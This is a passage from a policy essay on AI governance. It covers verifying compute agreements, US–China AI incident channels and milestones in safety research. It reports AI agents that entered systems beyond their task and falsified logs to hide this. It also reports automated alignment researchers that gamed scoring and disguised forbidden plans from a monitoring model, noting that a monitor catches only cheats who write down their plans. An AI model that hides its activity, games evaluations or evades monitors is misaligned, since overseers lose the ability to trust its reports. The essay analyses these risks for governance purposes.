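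Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work better when more people know about the cheating. Suppose each person who knows about a covert project has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance of exposure that year is about 92% if 500 people know, but under 10% if only 20 carefully chosen people know. These methods could become less effective as AI systems take over research, because a covert project would then need fewer people.

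### Engineering results from 2026

Some engineers are working on something narrower than full verification: showing that a data centre only runs existing models and doesn't train new ones. In ordinary training, racks of chips exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds, while answering users takes much less. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between racks and put a hard limit on the remaining connection. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte training update would take

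10¹² / 10⁷ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours.

But developers can train with less communication. Covenant-72B's developers compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them only every 30 steps. With the same method, a model with four-terabyte updates and ten-second steps would exchange about 27 gigabytes after every five minutes of computing, and each exchange would take 46 minutes. Training would be about ten times slower, which might not be enough to stop a patient cheater. It is unclear how well such methods work across thousands of racks.

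Regularly wiping each rack's memory could make cheating harder, because the rack would lose any progress it hadn't yet sent. Amodo Design, a hardware firm that prototypes this kind of verification, has tried it. Its first provable wipe reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

Zero-knowledge proofs could solve the secrecy problem by letting an owner prove mathematically that it ran an approved model without showing the model to anyone. In small-scale tests, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. If the verifier requests proofs for only one in a billion of the word fragments that a model produces, and each proof covers only that fragment, the extra work is 10⁶ / 10⁹ = 0.1% of the original computation. But each proof may also have to cover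 all the text that came before. With 10,000 earlier fragments, the extra work would be ten times the original computation.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya wants engineers to start by adding "inference-only" equipment to an existing data centre as a demonstration. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by MIRI, offers a first high-level design for a complete verification system and puts the privacy of AI users at the top of its list of required properties.

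Much still has to be built. Amodo Design graded the 17 pieces of engineering its approach needs. According to *Fides*, an open-source testbed for a network tap, four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Amodo also rated memory wipes as uncertain.

### Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how verification would work in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US–Chinese slowdown that the AI Futures Project recommends. Both countries would send auditors into chip factories and make sure new chips went only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Then they would move almost all the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country could inspect the other's whitesites and install monitoring devices there.

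According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion data centre. The two governments could probably afford this easily. One to two years looks optimistic, since work on most of the pieces Amodo graded had not started or was behind schedule.

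According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's authors estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. (A similar figure from the interview, about 99%, is the share of AI computing power that sits in large data centres their owners could declare.) If the world had 20 million AI chips, this would leave

0.015 × 20,000,000 = 300,000

unaccounted for. The low end of the authors' range for the hidden share is reportedly 0.1%, or 20,000 chips. These figures come from modelling, and in *Additional research for Plan A* the authors say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

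Suppose a hidden chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can manage in training. Working together, all 300,000 would take about ten days to do 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. But one country would probably control only some of them. If China owned 15% of the world's chips and hid 1.5% of those, it would have 45,000 hidden chips and need about two months. Even this smaller cluster would use about 60 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with servers and cooling. China could spread the chips over many buildings, but the slow connections between them would limit training.

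Plan A estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Meanwhile, the monitored projects would keep growing. If the world's stock of chips quadrupled to 80 million and inspectors tracked every new one, the hidden 300,000 would fall from 1.5% of the total to under 0.4%.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop AI development rather than manage its pace. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so developers have already exceeded the limit. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. They would bring the chips into monitored facilities,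 where monitors would first check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continues below a capability ceiling that both sides raise together | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | Developers publish how they train their models | Research towards superintelligence is illegal |
| Main use of verification | Keeping the monitored projects ahead of any hidden one | Stopping all large training runs |

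The lower limit makes verification much harder. At the same assumed speed, 1,000 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Inspectors would have to notice that 0.005% of a stock of 20 million chips was missing. RAND's layers are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they could miss a run just over MIRI's limit. A single violation of this size wouldn't be very dangerous today, because larger models are already public. MIRI chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

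### Who interprets the evidence

Even perfect instruments only produce evidence, which people have to interpret. Algorism points out in an essay that officials will have to judge whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, under great pressure and with reasons to prefer one answer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the two sides would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware, so verification isn't really "trustless".

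A calculation shows why alarms can be hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other side is running a covert project. A monitoring system raises an alarm 90% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

The alarm is probably false, but ignoring it would be reckless. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a real violation rises to 81%. This is a good reason to have several layers of verification, as long as they don't all rely on the same faulty chip registry.

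One reply is that Plan A relies on incentives rather than good judgement. It would put the newest data centres within the other side's reach, so that neither country could leave the deal and keep the additional computing power. This should deter a leader from deliberately breaking the agreement, but it does much less to stop a regulator from convincing himself that an awkward reading is harmless.

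The two sides could also agree beforehand how to respond to ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps that starts with a request for an explanation and goes on to focused investigations, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of some computers and partial penalties. Officials would still have to interpret the evidence, but a mistaken request for an explanation does far less damage than a mistaken accusation of cheating.

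### When dangerous training needs fewer chips

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years it has fallen by a factor of

3⁵ = 243,

so about 1,200 chips could do what takes 300,000 now. A run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to about 4 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's ban. Inspectors who still found 98.5% of all chips would be missing much more that mattered.

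MIRI proposes restricting the research itself and letting the parties change the thresholds. But research is much harder to verify than chips, because a few people can do some of it with little equipment. MIRI would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which work worst against small groups.

Plan A says that its deal can't last forever and proposes using the time it gains for safety research. It also predicts that the open projects will stay ahead, since they would get the better algorithms too. However, Kokotajlo wants developers to publish "basically everything" about how they train models, and a covert project could read all of it. He thinks openness would make safety research much better and help outsiders spot unsafe practices. It would also reduce what inspectors could leak, because there would be fewer secrets. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to a covert project depends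 on whether that project is short mainly of chips or of ideas. If it has enough chips, publishing would help it a great deal.

### Surveillance and control

A system built to monitor data centres could later be used to monitor much more. An earlier draft of the Chip Security Act limited this risk. It excluded consumer hardware and banned features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But Foster says he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a political opponent's data centre as easily as a smuggler's.

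Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large clusters and require several parties to approve any action against a chip's owner. These are sensible protections, and the size limit would keep ordinary computers private. But that limit would be hard to maintain if dangerous training no longer needed a large cluster, because inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller computers. Astral Codex Ten makes the related point that completely stopping improvements in algorithms and hardware could require measures that look authoritarian. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to want an agreement with an end date that only a court or legislature could extend.

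### If no agreement comes

Plan A estimates only a 5–20% chance that its plan or something like it will happen. Verification tools would be a risky investment if they were useful only in that case.

Location tools are useful even without a treaty. The US already restricts chip exports and wants to know where its chips go. A single leading project would also want to keep chips away from its rivals, so the score of 0 for verification tools in the earlier invented example was too low for this part of the goal. Attackers could use the registry of data centres to find targets, so companies and governments should keep exact addresses secret, even if they share totals.

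Tracking is also worth starting before anyone wants a treaty, because every chip that goes missing now will be harder to find later. If companies sell five million AI chips a year and 2% drop out of the records, each year of delay adds 100,000 chips that inspectors would have to find.

Checking what chips compute is less useful without an agreement, but governments could still use it on their own companies. Kokotajlo suggests a domestic rule under which developers use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. A regulator could enforce this only if it could tell these two uses apart, which is almost the same problem as telling whether a data centre is training models. He now thinks the US should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. This way, American companies would test the equipment before Chinese inspectors had to trust it.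 Baker and colleagues also suggest that reliable checks on how customers use exported chips could replace some bans on selling to whole countries.

IFP wants the US testing centre and industry to lead a consortium that would prototype and deploy verification tools. Public money matters more for these tools than for location tools. Nvidia can sell more chips if it can show where they are, but few companies will pay for a device that lets the Chinese government check their work.

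## Channels between rival governments

When an inspector finds something odd in a rival's data centre, the mildest response is to ask the rival government for an explanation. This only works if someone there answers, understands the question and is allowed to say something useful. A channel arranges this in advance. It is also useful when there is no agreement to verify, because an AI agent can still cause an international incident.

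| Channel | Who talks | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Ministers and diplomats | Make commitments | Either side can cancel them in protest |
| Unofficial expert dialogue ("Track II") | Scientists, former officials | Try out ideas that no government has approved | Nobody present can commit a government |
| Crisis line | Leaders or duty officers | Carry urgent messages | Useless if nobody answers |
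| Incident notification | Agencies that handle accidents | Warn the other side before it draws its own conclusions | The sender has to know about the accident |
| Technical exchange | Staff of AI institutes | Develop shared tests and vocabulary | Can pass on dangerous know-how |

A crisis line lets governments talk but doesn't oblige them to. A notification system commits each side to reporting certain events, whether by crisis line, embassy or e-mail.

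### An agent shuts down a hospital

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two countries would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The AI agent might belong to a company in one country and the hospital might be in the other.

B's investigators trace the attack to servers in A. An escaped agent may look to them just like an operation by A's intelligence service, and they put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Without a channel, B might wait days for an answer through the embassy while its military prepares as if the attack were deliberate and perhaps strikes back at A's networks.

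Now suppose A's government calls to say that it was an accident. It would probably say this after a real accident, but an attacker would say it too. If B would hear it after 95% of accidents and 90% of attacks, the chance of an attack becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 29%.

B has learned almost nothing, because the message costs nothing to fake. The call is worth much more if A also lists the computers the agent used, the passwords it stole and the other systems it entered. An attacker would rarely reveal these, because B could use them to end the attack. If A sends such details after 60% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, receiving them lowers the estimate to

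(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.

If the details never arrive, the estimate rises to about 49%. So once B expects A to report accidents, silence looks suspicious, even though A's government may be silent only because it doesn't know an accident happened. OpenAI took at least a month to discover that its agent had opened files on Australia's Medicare portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major companies report serious incidents.

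An honest government can also pass on false details. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. B should therefore give most weight to details it can check against its own records.

The warning also has to be quick. An agent that enters a new system every ten minutes could enter 432 systems in the 72 hours that New York's law allows for reporting most incidents.

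### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and no joint statement followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it hard to deny, though neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

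Unofficial dialogues could be more ambitious. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The scientists couldn't commit any government to the red lines, but they gave officials on both sides wording to start from.

Official talks resumed under President Trump. In May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post (2026). The first exchange took place in September alongside trade talks, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls it "candid, in-depth and constructive". When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. The American wording below is from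 a White House text that Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, and the Chinese wording is from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
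| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The difference in names may only be branding, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an incident channel needs a definition of an incident, and the name could make that definition less clear. If a fairly ordinary Chinese model attacked an American bank, it would clearly be an AI incident, but an official in a hurry might wonder whether it was an SI incident.

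The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In an emergency, the memorandum could matter more than the AI dialogue, because armed forces already have people on duty at all hours.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

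Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Neither promise appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In that account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. It would be unwise to rely on promises that only one side has announced.

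The formal exchange promised for November was separate from the summit. The two governments had set it for the 27th, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from six days before. As of 17 November, they hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

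玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on a source close to the negotiations, suggests that the negotiators define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also proposes consequences for a side that fails to report. These are sensible questions, and a written answer on just which incidents to report and how quickly would be more useful than another general statement about human control.

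### Learning from navies

The think tank IAPS proposes setting up a US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue before a crisis. This makes sense because people who have already argued over definitions will understand each other faster in an emergency.

One of IAPS's models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Its record is mixed. In August 2022, China cancelled a round of these talks in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024, so they were unavailable during one of the tensest periods in years.

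An older agreement between the American and Soviet navies did better. During the 1960s, their ships shadowed and harassed each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at its ships, and to signal what they were about to do. It didn't limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them.

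The agreement worked for several reasons. Both navies could lose ships and sailors in a collision, so both benefited from the rules. The rules were specific enough for a captain to follow at sea. Naval officers ran the meetings with little publicity, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement couldn't stop deliberate provocation. In 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

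The comparison with AI is imperfect, because two crews who collide both know it, while a government may not know that a company's agent has entered a foreign network. But the lesson about who runs the channel probably carries over. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first AI exchange, and officials prepared the next one within the framework for trade talks, according to United Daily News. People this senior can make commitments, but a quarrel over tariffs could halt their meetings. The US restricted remote access to some advanced chips on 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and it is mildly encouraging that the leaders still met three days later. It would be safer for ministers to negotiate the rules and for technical staff to run the channel, with standing permission to keep using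 it during a political dispute.

### Exchange between institutes

Triolo suggests that these staff could work in existing AI safety institutes. Some already belong to a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In 2025, members jointly tested AI agents for data leaks, cyber skills and help with fraud, partly to find out how much results depend on how each institute runs a test.

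This is useful groundwork, but it is mostly exchange among friendly governments. China isn't one of the founders, though it has a rough counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which IAPS describes as a pivotal development for the governance of frontier AI in China. The association and the American centre could start by running the same harmless test on an open-weight model and comparing results. Neither would have to show the other any secret models, and they would find out whether they mean the same thing by "loss of control". Tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons are a worse place to start, because the questions themselves can be dangerous.

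### How channels fare under the three plans

Channels between rival governments do substantial good under an agreed slowdown, because the governments need official talks to negotiate the limits and a quick way to clear up ambiguous evidence. In the earlier example, the chance of a covert project after a monitoring alarm was 32%, which is high enough to require an explanation but far too low to justify an accusation.

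With many developers, there are more agents and more companies that might lose control of one, so incident notification matters most. A line between Washington and Beijing covers only part of the problem, since the victim might be Australia or the agent might run on an open-weight model downloaded in a third country. Other governments will need to join the line, or at least have a number to call.

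The case for these channels is weaker under a plan that relies on a single leading project. The leader wants to hide how far ahead it is, and its rival has little reason to believe reassurances. But a misread accident could also be most dangerous under this plan, because the rival may already be considering sabotage. A crisis line would help even if the two sides shared no information about their models.

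A crisis line with narrow incident reports would probably be beneficial across scenarios, and the benefit would probably be substantial in each if preventing even one serious misunderstanding counts as substantial. Technical exchange is more doubtful because it could help the rival catch up if a single project is in the lead.

### Delay, leaks and false comfort

Critics worry that governments will hold talks instead of acting. Each side already suspects the other's motives. In July, Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared losing the race (Asia Times, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, the trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that the US seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

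Talks make it easier to postpone domestic rules, but they can also make those rules easier to adopt by weakening a common argument against regulating American developers, that China would take the lead. Trump made this argument before he announced the joint guardrails. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both adopted similar duties, neither could blame safety requirements for losing the race. Critics could therefore watch whether officials cite the talks to justify delaying domestic rules or adopting them.

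The worry about leaks is harder to answer, since A's message is credible to B partly because it reveals something. If A reports that an unreleased model broke into a bank through an unknown software flaw, B learns about both the model and the flaw. The best compromise is for A to share details about what happened inside B's own systems. B can check these details and may eventually find many of them in its logs anyway, and A doesn't have to explain how it trained the model. For expert dialogues, an IAPS brief suggests topics with little risk of leaking sensitive information.

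A channel could create false comfort if B holds back during a real attack because A has called it an accident, or if leaders take more risks with AI because they expect a phone call to prevent the worst. B can avoid the first mistake by treating an assurance without evidence as nearly worthless, as the calculation above suggests, and by continuing to defend its networks during the call. The second is harder to rule out, but a channel this modest seems unlikely to make leaders much bolder, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of September's summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

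### Telling a working channel from a ceremonial one

Governments can announce a channel in an afternoon, so an announcement is weak evidence that the channel works. A working channel has technical staff on duty at both ends who can reach the developer concerned within about an hour. It has a written threshold for reporting incidents and rules for when they must go to leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command and control should reach leaders quickly. The two sides also practise using it, sometimes at night and without warning, because an untested channel may fail in a crisis.

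The best evidence that a channel works would be a report that embarrasses the government sending it. If Washington told Beijing about a minor break-in by an American AI agent before Beijing had noticed it, both sides would have reason to take the next message seriously. The public might never hear about such a report, so outsiders will have to rely on weaker signs. These include whether the two governments publish the same definition of an incident and whether they keep the channel staffed through the next dispute over Taiwan or chips.

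## Milestones in safety research and in the ability to halt development

A call between governments can keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't make the next AI system safer. Developers also need to learn how to build more powerful systems safely, and to be able to stop development if they haven't learned how in time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts these two needs into a simple model in his essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three factors help:

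- Safety progress extends the range, for example through better ways to shape an AI's goals or limit what it can do.
- Risk evaluation shows how close the frontier is to the edge.
- Capability restraint is the ability to slow, steer or stop development before it crosses the edge.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it, and enough self-control to stand still until it melts. They can't choose how much slime there is. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Carlsmith is disturbed that many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

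### When the frontier leaves the range

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's frontier is at 100 and rises 15 points a year, while its safety range is at 110 and rises 9. The margin of 10 points shrinks by 6 a year, so the frontier leaves the range after

10 / (15 − 9) ≈ 1.67 years,

or 20 months. Slower development and faster safety work both delay this:

| Change | Frontier leaves the range after |
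|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| Development slows to 12 points a year | 40 months |
| Safety work speeds up to 12 points a year | 40 months |
| Both | Never, at these rates |
| Development stops for the first year | 50 months |

The one-year halt delays the crossing by 30 months because the range grows to 119 during the halt, and the new margin of 19 points then lasts another 38 months. But safety researchers learn a lot from studying the newest models, so a halt might slow their work too. If the range grew by only 3 points during the halt, the crossing would come 38 months after the halt began instead of 50.

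Bad risk evaluation can undo all this. A developer that overestimates its range by 5 points expects to reach the edge after 30 months, so it spends 10 months building unsafe systems that it believes are safe.

Real capability isn't a single number, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and no one has a unit for measuring the safety range. The example can help show what a proposed milestone would change, but it can't predict a date.

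### Which milestones make the path easier

Carlsmith calls his candidate milestones "waystations". He says a good one makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. Five of them do this to different degrees:

| Milestone | What it makes easier | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that do alignment research safely | Extending the range quickly | A way to check their work |
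| Global pause | Finding time for safety research | A plan for using the time and ending the pause |
| Enhanced human labour | Solving problems too hard for today's researchers | The technology, which may take many years |
| Formal verification | Proving that a system has some safety property | A precise statement of the right property |
| Far better risk forecasting | Knowing when to stop | The means and the will to stop |

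A global pause by itself does poorly on this test. According to Carlsmith, the leadership of MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, wants a pause followed by enhanced human labour, for example from whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The smarter researchers would then work on alignment. They would start with human motives, which is the attraction of the plan, but Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. People feel fairly safe around other people partly because no individual has a realistic chance of taking over the world, but a very fast emulated mind might.

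Formal verification would be the most convincing milestone, but "doesn't try to seize power" is much harder to write as a mathematical property than "never divides by zero". Better forecasting looks more achievable, and it might also create the will to halt development. Carlsmith makes a related point that if the main obstacle to a pause is political will rather than technology, it isn't clear how much AI labour alone would help bring one about.

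He is especially interested in AI systems that do alignment research. These systems are equally central to *The Checklist* by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic. *The Checklist* divides a company's work into three chapters. In the first, the company prepares. In the second, it has roughly human-level AI "do our homework", including finding ways to align systems much smarter than people. The third, when AI is broadly superhuman, has no tasks, because by then it would be too late to recover from a major error.

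Bowman's list is more practical than Carlsmith's, but it covers fewer ways of succeeding. It describes what one company should do if it stays near the frontier, and he considers staying there perhaps the company's top priority in the first chapter. In Carlsmith's terms, this means pushing the frontier to extend the range. That could be right if the best safety research requires the best models, though a company that sells those models might also believe it because it is convenient.

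### AI systems as alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a small experiment in which nine copies of its Claude model looked for ways to train a strong model under a weak one's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the possible improvement. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the AI researchers reached 97%. But their best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

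A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI researchers on ten known problems, including deception, obeying harmful requests, and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. For each problem, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours improving a small open-weight model. They repeated a short cycle:

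1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results so far.
2. Propose a training method and write it up before seeing how well it works.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send it to a separate evaluator and share the score.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that the method closes, combined over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is

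(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 43%.

A method therefore couldn't score well if it fixed only two of a problem's three versions. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities didn't count.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

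The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas, but no chance to test and improve them. On deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the AI researchers and 20% for the people. The human figure is an average over six people's proposals, though, and the AI's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The AI's result was also the highest of roughly 150 scores, and picking the highest favours lucky scores. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50% and random error typically moved a score by 5 points, the highest would be about 63%.

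Another test is closer to the situation Bowman has in mind, where a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final scores.

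Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance, but a few AI researchers tried to disguise forbidden plans from the reviewer. The monitor caught them partly because they wrote down what they were doing, which a more determined cheat might not do.

### Research that people can't easily check

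The August experiment suited automation because the benchmarks existed before it began. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but a later title includes "Well-characterized", which describes the result better. Much of alignment research consists of deciding what to measure and whether good results mean a model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such work "fuzzy" when it has no clear criteria for success, and think people are systematically bad at judging some of it.

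They argue that this could lead to a catastrophe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Developers train the AI systems that do the research partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their results may agree without being independent.

Suppose a developer runs five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw causes all five to miss it, the risk is about one in 50. The estimate that assumes independence would then be too low by a factor of about 2,000, even if the 10% figure is right for each test.

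Recent events support the concern about measurement. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour in question, but those tests might not detect other kinds of misalignment.

So AI systems can already help fix alignment failures that people know how to measure, for about $4 an hour in computing, compared with the $150 an hour Chen and colleagues paid people. This makes the path somewhat easier, because human researchers can spend more of their time looking for new failures and building tests for them. It could also make things worse. In the invented example, suppose automated research raises the measured safety range by 15 points a year while the true range still rises by 9. The developer sees a constant margin of 10 points and crosses the edge after 20 months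 without noticing.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is one way to make a developer explain why it thinks it is still inside the range. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill many people, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases.

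AI developers had mostly discussed safety cases as something to write before deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.) This extension is sensible because an agent can break into other people's systems while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, since each new level of capability can bring surprises.

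The document should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, someone from another team then writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders review both, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process and said that these and other new requirements were slowing releases.

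A good way to judge such rules is Bowman's LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI risk. Rules pass if another company that adopted them would still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everyone can see, even if the person in charge thought AI risk was mostly nonsense. The automatic stop would probably work, since it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but the veto wouldn't, because a company full of sceptics would never use it. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the safety case, but the people who can veto a run all work for OpenAI. Bowman wanted safety cases to be judged by outside organisations so widely trusted that a developer would look suspicious if it avoided them.

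The existence of a safety case is therefore a weak milestone. It would be better evidence if a company had stopped a training run because of a safety case, or if hostile outside experts had tried and failed to refute one.

### A switch built before anyone wants to use it

A veto is useless if nobody can carry it out. Halting one company's training run is easy enough, but halting AI development worldwide is very hard, so Barnett and Scher want governments to start building an off switch now. They admit that there isn't yet enough political will for a halt, and ask only that humanity keep the option.

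In the invented example, if the switch takes two years to build and governments start building it only when the frontier reaches the edge of the range, the frontier will be 12 points past that edge by the time they can halt development.

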